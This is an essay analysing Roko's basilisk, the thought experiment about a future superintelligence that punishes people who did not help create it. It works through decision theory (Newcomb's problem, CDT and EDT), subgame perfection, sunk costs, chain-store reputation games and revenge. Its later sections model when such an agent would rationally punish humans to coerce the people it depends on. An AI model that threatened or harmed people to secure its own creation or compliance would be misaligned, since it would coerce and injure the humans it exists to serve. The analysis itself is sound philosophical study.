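# Would a rational agent punish people who did not help to create it?

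## The threatened punishment and the ideas needed to judge it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future artificial agent that punishes people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog on rationality and artificial intelligence founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. It is named after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because if the argument were sound, reading it would put the reader in danger. Most people who discussed the argument at the time thought it was wrong, but it is harder to say exactly why, because the obvious objection rests on a view of rational choice that philosophers still dispute.

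The events in the scenario come in a fixed order:

1. A person, the target, learns that a powerful agent might one day exist and might punish people who held back.
2. The target helps to create it, with money or work, or does not.
3. The agent comes into existence, or it does not.
4. If it exists, it works out what the target did, and then punishes or spares.

Nothing the agent does at step 4 can change step 2. The punishment can influence the target only through the target's own expectation of it, formed before the agent exists to send a warning. A threat meant to work because the target predicts it, without any signal from the one making it, is an acausal threat. It can only work on people who have thought about the agent, which is why Roko's agent punishes only people who knew about it.

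### What Roko claimed

The agent Roko had in mind was benevolent. Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent system should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Such a system would save lives, so the sooner it existed the better. In the passage that survives in LessWrong's later account, Roko raised the possibility that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks (dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) and gave less than their whole disposable income to the cause. People who expected this would give more, and their money would make a good future more likely. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian, who judges acts by the total welfare they produce, would accept that sort of injustice.

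RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience and fringe ideas, reproduces more of the post in its article *Roko's basilisk*. In the post, Roko imagines a future of plenty for people who had ignored existential risk altogether and, oddly, a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to reduce it. Roko supposes that the agent would single out people who had thought the argument through, since they had the best chance of modelling how it would reason.

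Roko claimed that if people build this agent, it may well punish those who held back. He took that prospect as a reason not to build an agent of this design, and in the comments he asked for one that "can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). The same claim can also be taken as a reason to help, and people often retell it as a recruiting pitch in which one must help to build the machine or suffer for it. The RationalWiki article opens by likening the idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief outweighs whatever one gives up by believing.

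The recruiting version does have some basis in what Roko wrote, though. He also suggested a cheap way for worried donors to escape punishment. They could firmly resolve to give any lottery winnings to AI research, then buy a ticket. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, so some version of the donor wins and donates the money. When a commenter asked whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure". He seems to have taken the threat seriously enough to want to pay to avoid it, while also wanting nobody to build the AI that would make it.

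Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within four hours and banned the subject from the site for more than five years. He later explained that he had thought Roko's own argument obviously wrong but feared that some unknown variant of it might work. Most other users also rejected the argument, mainly because they thought an agent that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for their past choices.

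### Sunk costs, threats, policies and commitments

A *sunk cost* is a past loss or expense that no present choice can change. Suppose someone with a non-refundable concert ticket has a headache on the evening of the concert. The ticket price is sunk, but the three hours at the concert are not, so they should consider only the hours when deciding whether to go. At step 4 of the scenario, the target's failure to help is sunk, along with any delay it caused. The effort and computing power needed for a punishment are not sunk, because the agent can still use them for something else.

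A *threat* here is a declared or foreseeable policy of harming someone unless they comply, when carrying out the harm would also leave the person making the threat worse off. A landlord who will let the flat to someone else if the tenant does not sign is not making a threat in this sense. He wants to let the flat anyway, so the tenant has no reason to doubt that he will. A landlord who says he will burn the building down is making a threat, and the tenant has good reason to doubt that he would do it, because he would lose the building.

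A *policy* is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation it might observe. Here, the agent observes whether the target helped and then either punishes or spares them. Of the four possible policies (spare everyone, punish everyone, punish only those who helped, and punish only those who did not help), only the last gives the target a reason to help.

An agent choosing an act decides whether to punish one person who has already held back from helping. If it chooses a policy instead, it compares the four rules and counts in each rule's favour whatever people would do because they expected the agent to follow it. Some decision theories, including updateless and functional decision theory, are based on comparing whole policies.

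A *commitment* is a step that fixes one's later conduct, leaving no choice to make when the time comes. Someone who hands over the car keys before a party has made a commitment about driving home, but someone who only resolves not to drive will have to choose again at midnight. Roko's use of "precommitted" overlooks a timing problem. The agent cannot take any step until it exists, and by then the target has already chosen.

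### Newcomb's problem

Whether punishing could be rational at step 4 depends on what makes an act rational, and there are two long-standing rival accounts. According to *causal decision theory* (CDT), one should choose the act whose expected effects are best. According to *evidential decision theory* (EDT), one should choose the act that gives the best expected outcome once one knows it has been chosen. According to LessWrong, CDT is the more popular of the two among working decision theorists.

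Both theories use the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it in a form that comes to this:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* if *a*) × U(*o*)

To calculate the expected utility of an act *a*, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome, U(*o*), by its probability if one does *a*, P(*o* if *a*), and adds up the results. Evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about what "if" means here. An evidential decision theorist reads P(*o* if *a*) as an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely *o* is given the news that one does *a*. A causal decision theorist asks how likely *o* would be if one did *a* while everything that *a* does not cause stayed the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also distinguishes the two theories by whether the dependence of outcomes on acts is causal or merely evidential.

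Yudkowsky and Soares give a small example in which the two readings differ greatly. Someone may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. If we learn that she took the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a man nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100 and the rest of the world were unchanged, she would be $99 poorer.

In everyday choices the two theories nearly always agree, because an act is usually good evidence only for the things it causes. The standard case where they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person is offered two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already filled the boxes, and put the million in box B only after predicting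 that she would take box B alone.

The evidential calculation favours taking one box. If the person takes only box B, there is a 99% chance that it is full, and her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, there is a 1% chance that box B is full, and her expected payoff is $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000. With these sums, taking one box has the higher expected payoff as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

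A causal decision theorist reasons that the $1,000,000 is either in box B or not, and that nothing the person does now can change that. If *p* is the probability that box B is full, taking only box B is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and taking both boxes is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. People who reason this way typically get only $1,000, because the predictor foresaw their choice and left box B empty.

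That seems to count against CDT, but EDT also gives bad advice in some cases. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, smoking does no harm. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while people without the lesion get the cancer only 1% of the time. An evidential decision theorist who would enjoy smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion, even though abstaining does not lower her risk of cancer. Refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, but they also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

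Causal decision theorists defend their theory by comparing Newcomb's problem to the smoking case. They argue that leaving $1,000 on the table is as silly as abstaining from smoking, and that Newcomb's predictor just happens to pay people for being irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the predictor pays for a predicted choice, however a person arrives at it, so anyone who can be relied on to take one box can get the million. They add that a follower of causal decision theory would sign a contract binding him to take one box if it were offered before the prediction, because signing would *cause* the million to be there, but he would decline a contract never to smoke. By his own standards, then, the two cases differ, and in Newcomb's problem he wishes he could have committed beforehand to the choice he will later refuse to make.

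### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

In a prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose now that the other player is an exact copy of oneself, sitting in a separate room, facing the same choice and reasoning about it in the same way. With the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares give, one table serves for this game and for Newcomb's problem:

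| One's own choice | Box B is full / the copy cooperates | Box B is empty / the copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B / cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes / defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist sees that the lower row pays $1,000 more in each column, so she defects. Her copy does the same, and they get $1,000 each. An evidential decision theorist reasons that her copy will do whatever she does, so only the top left and bottom right cells are possible. She cooperates and gets $1,000,000. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems are the same.

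When a player faces its copy, neither player's choice affects the other's, but the choices match because the same reasoning produces both. This link is called *logical dependence*, and it can also hold between a decision and someone's accurate model of it. Yudkowsky tried to account for it in timeless decision theory, his theory at the time of Roko's post, and Roko built his argument on that theory.

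His scenario resembles Newcomb's problem. The target is in the predictor's position, because she guesses what the agent will do and decides on that basis whether to help, before the agent acts. The agent is in the position of the person facing the boxes. By the time it chooses, the target has either helped or not. The resources it would use to punish her correspond to the $1,000 in box A, which it can keep or give up. The cases differ in two important ways. The agent knows what the target did, so an agent that punishes gives up the $1,000 already knowing that the other box is empty. And Newcomb's predictor is right 99 times in 100, whereas the target is a human trying to predict a machine that does not exist yet.

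There are two decisions to judge, made at different times by parties who never meet. The first is whether the target should give the threat any weight. The second is whether the agent, once it exists, would have a reason to carry out the punishment.

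## Why punishing gains the agent nothing once it exists

The agent decides last, and its decision is easier to judge than the target's. In this example, which uses invented numbers, Ann is a target. Helping to create the agent would leave her worse off by 2 and would raise the chance that it ever exists from 0.5 to 0.6. Existing is worth 100 to the agent, counting everything it could then achieve, and not existing is worth 0. Punishing Ann would leave the agent worse off by 1 and Ann worse off by 50.

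Suppose the agent exists and has worked out what Ann did. The illustration then has four possible outcomes:

| | The agent punishes Ann | The agent spares Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helped | Agent 99, Ann −52 | Agent 100, Ann −2 |
| Ann did not help | Agent 99, Ann −50 | Agent 100, Ann 0 |

Ann's choice has already fixed the row, and the agent can choose only the column. In both rows it gets 99 by punishing and 100 by sparing, so a causal decision theorist would tell it to spare her whatever she did. The same would hold for any loss from punishing, however small, because the agent gets nothing in return.

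Ann's help would have been worth something to the agent beforehand, since it would have added 0.1 to its chance of existing. The table doesn't include that gain because an agent that already exists has the whole 100 whether or not Ann helped.

### Reasoning back to Ann's choice

Ann chooses first, but what she should do depends on what the agent would do later. Game theorists handle such cases by backward induction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes as reasoning from the final outcomes back to the choices that lead to them. They work out the last decision first, take its result as given, and then work out the decision before it.

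In the illustration, the agent decides last, and it spares Ann whether or not she helped. If Ann foresees this, she expects to lose 2 by helping and nothing by not helping, so she does not help.

Ann would have helped if she had believed the threat. If she were certain that the agent would punish her for holding back, not helping would mean a 0.5 chance of losing 50. That is an expected loss of 25, and she would give up 2 to avoid it. Less than certainty would also be enough. If *q* is the probability she gives to an existing agent punishing her, her expected loss from holding back is 25*q*, which is more than 2 whenever *q* is above 0.08.

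The conclusion about Ann is therefore shakier than the conclusion about the agent. The agent spares her whatever she believes, because 100 is more than 99. But Ann declines to help only if she is at least 92% sure that the agent will spare her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that backward induction assumes players who know everything relevant to their situation and use all of it. A human guessing at the motives of a machine that nobody has built yet may fall well short of that. Even if fear leads some people to help, the agent still has no reason to punish the others.

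In one version of the story on LessWrong, an earlier agent, Alice, can read the source code of a later one, Bob. If Alice finds that Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), she knows he would not waste resources punishing her for a one-off choice she has already made, so he cannot blackmail her.

### Empty threats

Someone might still argue that Ann should help because the agent would otherwise punish her, and that the agent loses nothing by having this policy because Ann helps and it never has to punish her. Ann's policy of helping and the agent's policy of punishing those who don't help do form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing policy while the other's stayed the same. If Ann didn't help, her expected loss would rise from 2 to 25. If the agent switched to sparing everyone, it would save nothing, because Ann has helped and there is nobody to punish.

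But a Nash equilibrium can be a poor guide to what rational players would do. In the illustration, it is also a Nash equilibrium for Ann to hold back and the agent to spare everyone. So is a perverse arrangement in which Ann holds back because the agent would punish people who *helped*. If she helped, she would lose 2 for certain and another 50 with probability 0.6, an expected loss of 32. She therefore holds back, and the agent again never has to carry out its policy. The definition allows such cases because it does not depend on what players would actually do in situations that never arise.

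The economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter test in 1965. A subgame is the part of a game that starts from a single decision and includes everything that can follow it. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

In the illustration, one subgame begins when the agent exists and finds that Ann did not help. Only the agent has a move left, and it gets 99 if it punishes her and 100 if it spares her. Punishing her leaves the agent worse off, so the equilibrium in which Ann helps because the agent would otherwise punish her fails the test. The perverse arrangement fails in the subgame where Ann has helped. In the only equilibrium that passes, Ann does not help and the agent spares everyone.

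Selten first called such equilibria "perfect". In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* he renamed them "subgame perfect" and kept "perfect" for a stricter concept. He also observed that one cannot detect subgame perfection in a game's normal form, the table that gives the payoffs for each combination of strategies. That table leaves out the order of moves, and the objection to punishing Ann depends entirely on that order.

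Selten shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics. In his *Award ceremony speech*, Karl-Göran Mäler called the threats that Selten's test rules out "empty", because carrying them out is not in a player's interest when the occasion arises.

Economists mostly apply the test to more ordinary threats. In *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, Rasmusen (2005) works through the case of a monopolist who threatens a price war against any firm that enters his market. The monopolist makes 300 if the other firm stays out, so he wants it to believe the threat. If it enters, he can share the market, which gives him 50 and the newcomer 40, or fight, which gives him 0 and costs the newcomer 10. Once the firm has entered, sharing pays him more than fighting. The other firm can see this in advance, so it enters.

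Rasmusen's second example is the nuisance suit. A plaintiff with a weak claim sues in the hope of a settlement, although a trial would cost him more than he could expect to win. The defendant refuses to settle because the plaintiff would drop the case rather than go to trial. Rasmusen adds that this holds even if a trial would cost the defendant far more than the plaintiff. Likewise, if the agent could make Ann lose 5,000 instead of 50, a suspicion of only 0.08% would be enough to make helping worthwhile for her, but the agent would still get 99 from punishing her and 100 from not punishing her.

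The equilibrium in which the monopolist's threat works is also fragile. Rasmusen points out that planning to fight costs the monopolist nothing only while he is certain that nobody will enter the market. If there is even a small chance that somebody will, perhaps by mistake, sharing the market becomes the better plan. Roko's agent could hardly be certain that everyone would help. It would probably find many people who had heard of it and done nothing, and punishing each of them would use resources.

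### Yudkowsky's objection, and what EDT recommends

In a 2014 Reddit thread, which LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk is that an agent following through on its threat "just expends resources at no gain to itself". He added that, in terms of causal decision theory, carrying out the threat cannot improve the past because the future does not cause the past.

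Yudkowsky did not think that this first objection settled the matter, since many people are uncomfortable with causal decision theory's advice to defect in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. He argued that if one describes blackmail in the same formal terms as the dilemma, most challenges to mutual defection also apply to the objection.

EDT is an exception, at least when the agent knows that it exists and what Ann did. Someone playing against her copy learns from her own choice what the copy will do, but the agent's choice gives it no news about Ann. It already knows that she did not help, and learning that it will punish her cannot make it any likelier that she did. Nor can punishing be evidence that the agent exists, since it gives that a probability of 1 already. The expected utilities in the illustration are therefore the same as before:

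EU(punish) = 1 × 99 = 99

EU(spare) = 1 × 100 = 100

A small change to Newcomb's problem has the same effect. If box B were transparent and an evidential decision theorist could see that it was empty, she would take both boxes and leave with $1,000 instead of nothing.

An agent that knew less might reason differently, depending on what it didn't know. If it were unsure only about what Ann did, it would still get 100 for sparing her and 99 for punishing her in either row of the illustration. To reason differently there, it would have to doubt its own existence, which is at least a strange doubt. Suppose instead that Ann's help would also have brought the agent into existence sooner, and that it has not yet looked up what she did. It might then take its own readiness to punish as a sign that she had foreseen that readiness and helped. Once it looks up what she did, it no longer has that reason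 to punish.

In an online discussion called *(Why) Does the Basilisk Argument fail?*, one commenter gave a general version of the causal objection, that no rational agent carries out a threat unless doing so would cause some benefit. Another participant replied that punishing could bring a benefit, because the agent might suspect that it is in a simulation whose operator will punish it for failing to punish. In the illustration, the agent would do better to punish Ann if it saw a chance of just over 1% that sparing her would make it lose the whole 100.

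This would be an ordinary causal reason, but a weak one. A third commenter compared the basilisk to Pascal's wager, where one can easily imagine many gods with different demands. A simulator who punishes cruelty is as easy to imagine as one who punishes leniency. Unless the agent has evidence about which is more likely, considering simulators gives it no more reason to punish Ann than to spare her, and punishing her still leaves it worse off by 1.

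### Is Ann's failure to help a sunk cost?

People often explain the objection by saying that Ann's failure to help is a sunk cost. In *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy*, the philosopher Ryan Doody gives a definition we can use to check this. Roughly, a person honours sunk costs if she chooses one option over another but would have chosen the other had she not already incurred the costs, all else equal. In his example, someone with a $100 opera ticket would rather stay at home, and would do so if she had found the ticket, but she goes because she paid for it.

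Doody notes that honouring sunk costs appears to break a principle called separability, which requires choosing at each point as one would if the decision tree began there. Backward induction treats the agent's choice this way. Rasmusen likewise says that the reasoning behind subgame perfection partly involves ignoring sunk costs. The sunk-cost label fits the argument to that extent.

The opera comparison fits less well as a description of what would tempt the agent to punish. The opera-goer feels that she should go because going would continue something she has paid for. The 2 that Ann kept was her own, and punishing her would not continue anything the agent had invested in.

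Doody gives a variant closer to the agent's position. A customer asks the opera's ticket office to change a $1,000 bill, and the clerk mistakenly hands over nine $100 bills and an opera ticket that looks like a tenth. The customer has lost $100, as the opera-goer did, but Doody says he would feel no particular pressure to go. He concludes that the pressure depends on having spent the money on purpose. Like the customer, the agent did not deliberately spend whatever it lost through Ann.

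The agent may not have lost anything. In the illustration, Ann denied it an extra 0.1 chance of existing, but it came to exist anyway. Roko's agent has a better claim to a loss, because less money might have delayed its start, so that it saved fewer lives, but punishing donors would not bring back any of those lives.

Sunk costs can sometimes make a threat more believable. In Rasmusen's example, the nuisance plaintiff pays a lawyer the whole fee in advance, with no refund. Going to trial then costs the plaintiff nothing extra, so any chance of winning makes it worthwhile, and the defendant has reason to settle. An agent that had irrecoverably spent its 1 on preparing the punishment would be in a weaker position, because the plaintiff might still win something at trial, while the agent would have 99 whether it punished Ann or not.

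### Defences of honouring sunk costs

Some philosophers argue that honouring sunk costs is not always irrational. If they are right, the agent might have a reason to punish, but only if their reasons for honouring sunk costs apply to its situation.

Robert Nozick, in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*, defended the habit of honoring sunk costs as a way of binding oneself. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives an example. Someone who hates to waste a ticket can buy one on Friday to make herself more likely to go to a concert on Saturday. She can also show the ticket to a friend who doubts she will come, and if he knows about her habit, he has good reason to believe her.

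This shows that buying the ticket on Friday can be sensible. It is less clear whether going on Saturday is also rational, and Doody remarks that a person can sensibly exploit her own future irrationality. But the agent does not exist until Ann has chosen, so it cannot commit itself beforehand, as the ticket buyer does on Friday, or show her that it has.

Nozick also thought that principles help people resist temptation. According to University of Vermont notes on his chapter, breaking one principle also breaks the principle of not breaking principles, so each lapse is worse than it looks. An agent with a principle of punishing everyone who did not help create it might therefore count sparing Ann as a loss of more than 1. But it would first need a reason to adopt that principle. By the time it could adopt one, a principle of sparing everyone would leave it better off and be just as easy to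 keep.

In a reply to Nozick, Steele (1996) defended the economists' rule that people should count only the costs they can still avoid. By that rule, the agent should count only the 1 it would spend on punishing.

Thomas Kelly's *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004) defends honouring sunk costs without relying on self-control. According to a summary in *The sunk cost fallacy is actually not always a fallacy* (2020), Kelly rejects the conventional view that honouring them is irrational. He mainly argues that what people do now can redeem what they or others did before, because the value of an action depends partly on what happens later. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes one of his examples: if others have made great sacrifices for a valuable goal, one might prefer that "their sacrifices not be in vain". In *Sunk Costs*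 (2004), the Crooked Timber blogger Brian found several interesting points in the paper, but the fallacy still reminded him of the Boston Red Sox, who kept playing Tony Clark long after it was clear he would not justify his $5,000,000 salary.

An agent might punish Ann to redeem the sacrifices of the people who helped create it. Those who wanted the agent to exist have already succeeded, and hurting Ann adds nothing to that. The case is a little better for people who helped only out of fear. If the agent spares everyone, they gave up 2 each for protection they never needed, and punishing Ann would at least make their caution look wise. That seems a poor way to redeem their sacrifice, since Ann loses 50 and the helpers get nothing back. An agent could still want it enough to give up 1 for it, but its payoffs would then differ from those in the illustration.

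*Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) argues that it is irrational to care about sunk costs, but that a past investment is not a sunk cost while one can still change its significance, roughly what it contributes to one's excellence as an agent who pursues goals over time. That might justify finishing a long project of one's own. But Ann's decision was never one of the agent's projects, so punishing her could not improve the significance of the agent's earlier efforts.

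Doody's own defence starts from what he calls diachronic misfortune, which a person suffers when her series of choices leaves her worse off than another series she could have chosen. Carrying on with a failing project can hide this from other people and from her later self. Doody thinks social creatures can reasonably care about hiding it, because they depend on others seeing them as good teammates. The agent has no such misfortune to hide, because it had no choices to make before Ann made hers. If it punished her, it would suffer one, because it would end up with 99 when it could have had 100.

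### What the argument assumes

The comparison between 99 and 100 leaves out anything else the agent might gain from punishing, so it holds only under three assumptions. First, no other people or systems are still deciding how to treat the agent. If some were, a reputation for carrying out threats might be worth more than 1 to it. Second, the agent has no desire to punish for its own sake, since a vengeful agent might value Ann's suffering at more than 1. Third, the agent is not bound by an earlier commitment. If its designers had fixed its conduct in advance, it would have no choice left to make.

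## Reputation, revenge and advance commitment as causal reasons to punish

An agent that still needs things from people could gain by frightening them, and hurting Ann might do that. Economists have studied this kind of reason to punish mainly through a game about a chain store, which Reinhard Selten published in 1978.

*The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (Trockel, 1986) describes a chain with one branch in each of 20 towns. In each town, one local firm may open a rival shop. The firms decide one after another, and each sees everything that happened before its turn. If a firm stays out, the chain makes 5 in that town and the firm makes 1 by using its money elsewhere. If the firm enters, the chain can either share the market, and both make 2, or start a price war, and both make 0.

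With a single town, the firm would enter and the chain would share. With 20, one might expect the chain to fight the first few firms to deter the rest. Suppose it fights the first seven and makes nothing in those towns. If the next nine firms then stay out, it makes 9 × 5 = 45, already more than the 20 × 2 = 40 it would make by sharing in every town.

Backward induction rules out fighting early entrants to deter later ones. In the last town the chain has no later firm to deter, so it shares the market, and the last firm enters whatever happened earlier. A fight in the 19th town therefore cannot deter the last firm, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so all 20 firms enter. Selten called this result a paradox because he found deterrence more plausible than his own theory's solution.

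### What a small doubt changes

Selten's argument works only if every firm is sure that the chain prefers sharing to fighting. *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) drops that assumption. In its version, the firms think there is a small probability, *p*, that the chain is tough, meaning that it likes fighting and always fights. An ordinary chain can then gain by fighting, because the firms may mistake it for a tough one.

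They also simplified the payoffs. A firm gets 0 if it stays out. If it enters, it gets *b* when the chain shares and *b* − 1 when the chain fights, where *b* is between 0 and 1. A firm therefore stays out whenever the probability of a fight is above *b*. The chain gets 1 less from fighting than from sharing, and more than 1 from each firm that stays out.

In the last town only a tough chain would fight, so the last firm stays out if *p* is above *b*. If *p* is below *b*, an ordinary chain in the second-to-last town fights some of the time in equilibrium. If it always fought, the last firm would learn nothing from a fight and would enter anyway. If it never fought, a fight would prove the chain tough, so an ordinary chain could scare off the last firm by fighting once. It therefore fights just often enough that the last firm, after seeing a fight, thinks the chain is tough with probability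 exactly *b*. By Bayes' rule, that probability equals *p* divided by the overall chance of a fight, so the overall chance of a fight is *p*/*b*. The second-to-last firm stays out if *p*/*b* is above *b*, which is the same as *p* being above *b*².

Each extra town multiplies the threshold by *b*. With *n* firms still to decide, the next one stays out if *p* is above *bⁿ*. In Kreps and Wilson's example, *b* is 1/2 and the firms initially think there is a 1/10 chance that the chain is tough. Since 1/16 is below 1/10 and 1/8 is above it, the firms stay out until only three are left. Even a one in a thousand chance would keep them out while more than ten remained. The chain rarely has to fight, and over a long series it earns almost as much per town as if nobody could enter.

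Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result in the same year. According to Trockel, the unusual chain in their version can only fight. Paul Milgrom also pointed out to Kreps and Wilson that their result can hold even if every firm knows the chain is ordinary, so long as each is unsure whether the others know.

Trockel tried to justify deterrence without assuming any doubt about what the chain wants. He lets the chain choose its response first, without the firm seeing it, because the response matters only if the firm enters. Deterrence is then an equilibrium even by a strict test, though he admits that this does not make deterrence more plausible in a single town. His reordering would be hard to apply to Ann's case, because the agent cannot choose anything before she does.

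### An agent that still needs help

Suppose the agent exists but still depends on people, perhaps for electricity, computer chips or legal permission. Suppose also that three people, each with the same stakes as Ann, decide in turn whether to help it. Helping lowers a person's payoff by 2, and being punished for refusing lowers it by 50. Each person's help is worth more to the agent than the 1 it loses by punishing someone. If we rescale the payoffs so that the punishment counts as 1, the temptation to refuse, *b*, is 2/50, or 0.04.

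The table gives the smallest suspicion that would make the next person help or keep the next firm out. Suspicion means the probability that the agent is vindictive in the first case, and that the chain is tough in the second.

| Still to decide | *b* = 0.5 (chain store) | *b* = 0.04 (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.16% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 0.0064% |

The severity of the punishment matters a great deal here, although it made no difference when the agent compared only 99 and 100. A harsher punishment makes *b* smaller, so a weaker suspicion is enough.

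Now suppose these three people are watching how the agent treats Ann. They think there is a 1% chance that it is vindictive, and they expect a vindictive agent to punish her. If it spares her, they conclude that it is harmless, and all three refuse to help. If it punishes her, it loses 1, but the first two people help because 1% is above their thresholds of 0.0064% and 0.16%. The third refuses because there is nobody after him to influence, so only a truly vindictive agent would punish him, and 1% is below his threshold of 4%. Each person's help is worth more than 1 to the agent, so under CDT it should punish Ann.

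This reason does apply to someone who chose before the agent existed. Ann could have worked out in advance that the agent would need other people and might make an example of her. The harm would no longer count as a threat in the sense used so far, because the agent would benefit from carrying it out. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) suggests calling the announcement of such a harm a "warning".

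The argument depends heavily on the three people seeing Ann's case as similar to their own. She held back from creating a machine that could not yet ask her for anything, while they would be refusing one that can. If they think that even a vindictive agent would resent only direct refusals, they would learn nothing from its sparing Ann. The agent would then do better to wait and punish the first person who refuses it. With enough people still to decide, perhaps nobody would refuse, and it would keep its reputation without having to punish anyone, whereas punishing Ann would certainly lower its payoff by 1.

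An impatient agent would have less reason to punish someone who did not help create it. Kreps and Wilson found that a chain store that cares little enough about later profits shares the market the first time a firm enters, instead of fighting it.

The people the machine needs might also fight back. Kreps and Wilson consider a chain store that repeatedly faces the same opponent, who may also be tough and enter the market even if the chain fights. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and each may keep up a costly fight, hoping the other will give in first. A new machine that depends on one government or one power company is in a similar position. People who see it hurting those who did not pay for its creation may decide to switch it off.

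### An agent that needs nobody

If Roko's superintelligence no longer needs anyone's help, it is like the chain in the last town, which shares the market even if it has fought in every other town. A reputation for punishing no longer benefits the agent, so it again gets 99 by punishing Ann and 100 by sparing her.

There may be a period when the agent can already hurt people but still needs them, and it would have to punish Ann publicly during that period. If it waited until it was secure, it would no longer have this reason to punish her. The more extravagant punishments in retellings of the basilisk, such as torturing a simulated copy of someone long dead, seem to require an agent so powerful that human opinion would hardly matter to it.

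The agent might still care about its reputation with other powerful systems. But those systems would want to know how it treats rivals that can bargain with it, and they would probably learn little about that from seeing it punish Ann.

### Wanting revenge

An agent with no reputation to build might simply want to punish people who held back. If punishing Ann is worth *v* to it, the agent in the illustration gets 99 + *v* by punishing her and 100 by sparing her, so under CDT it should punish her whenever *v* is above 1. CDT ranks acts only by how well they serve the agent's desires, whatever those are. A desire for revenge can concern something done before the agent existed, so this reason also applies to Ann.

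The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses revenge to defend CDT. In his example, Stormy knows of an indiscretion by Donald and considers blackmailing him. Donald could refuse and expose her, which would hurt them both, but paying would hurt him less. If he cares only about his own losses, he pays, and because Stormy can foresee this, she blackmails him. If he is proud enough to prefer hurting them both to paying, it is rational for him to refuse, and she has no reason to blackmail him.

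Schwarz concludes that people who follow CDT but have "a vengeful streak" rarely face blackmail. He argues that standing up to blackmailers is useful, but that this is no reason to adopt a new decision theory, because people can get much the same protection by caring about different things. He suggests that such situations came up often in human evolution, and recommends books by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn for a fuller account.

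A desire for revenge only deters people who know about it. Schelling imagines a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. Drivers likewise keep away from taxis because they know taxi drivers do not mind a few dents.

Ann has no comparable evidence. To have a reason to help, she would have to suspect that an unbuilt machine would specifically resent people who knew it could exist and did not help to create it. A general taste for cruelty in the machine would not give her that reason.

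It is also hard to see where such a desire would come from. The evolutionary explanation relies on many encounters between creatures that learn about each other's tempers. Before Ann chose, the agent had not met anyone. It might acquire a grudge by accident, but Ann has no more reason to expect that than to expect it to be especially fond of people who left it alone.

The agent might want to make itself vengeful so that people would be afraid to refuse it in future. But it would judge that change by the desires it already had. Resenting Ann as well would then leave it 1 worse off and bring it nothing, unless her punishment helped to frighten others. It would do better to resent only people who refused it later.

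The agent's designers could still have given it a desire for revenge. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build one that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. Roko's agent was supposed to care about people too. Making it vengeful as well would give it conflicting desires, and it would need a much stronger desire for revenge before it punished anyone. If the agent in the illustration counted each unit of Ann's loss as a loss of its own, punishing her would leave it with 99 − 50 = 49. The desire for revenge would then have to be worth more than 51 to it, instead of more than 1.

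### Schelling on binding oneself

An agent that gains nothing by punishing might still do it if an earlier step had left it no choice. Schelling argued that people take such steps because, in bargaining, the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself.

In one of his examples, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes a legally enforceable bet with a third person, under which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying the house for $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him. His claim has become true, and the seller can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

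A threat needs the same kind of support. Schelling says that if a man threatens to blow himself and another person up unless she closes the window, she will not believe him unless he has somehow left himself no choice. Schelling defines a threat as a commitment to a response that takes effect only if the other party does the wrong thing first.

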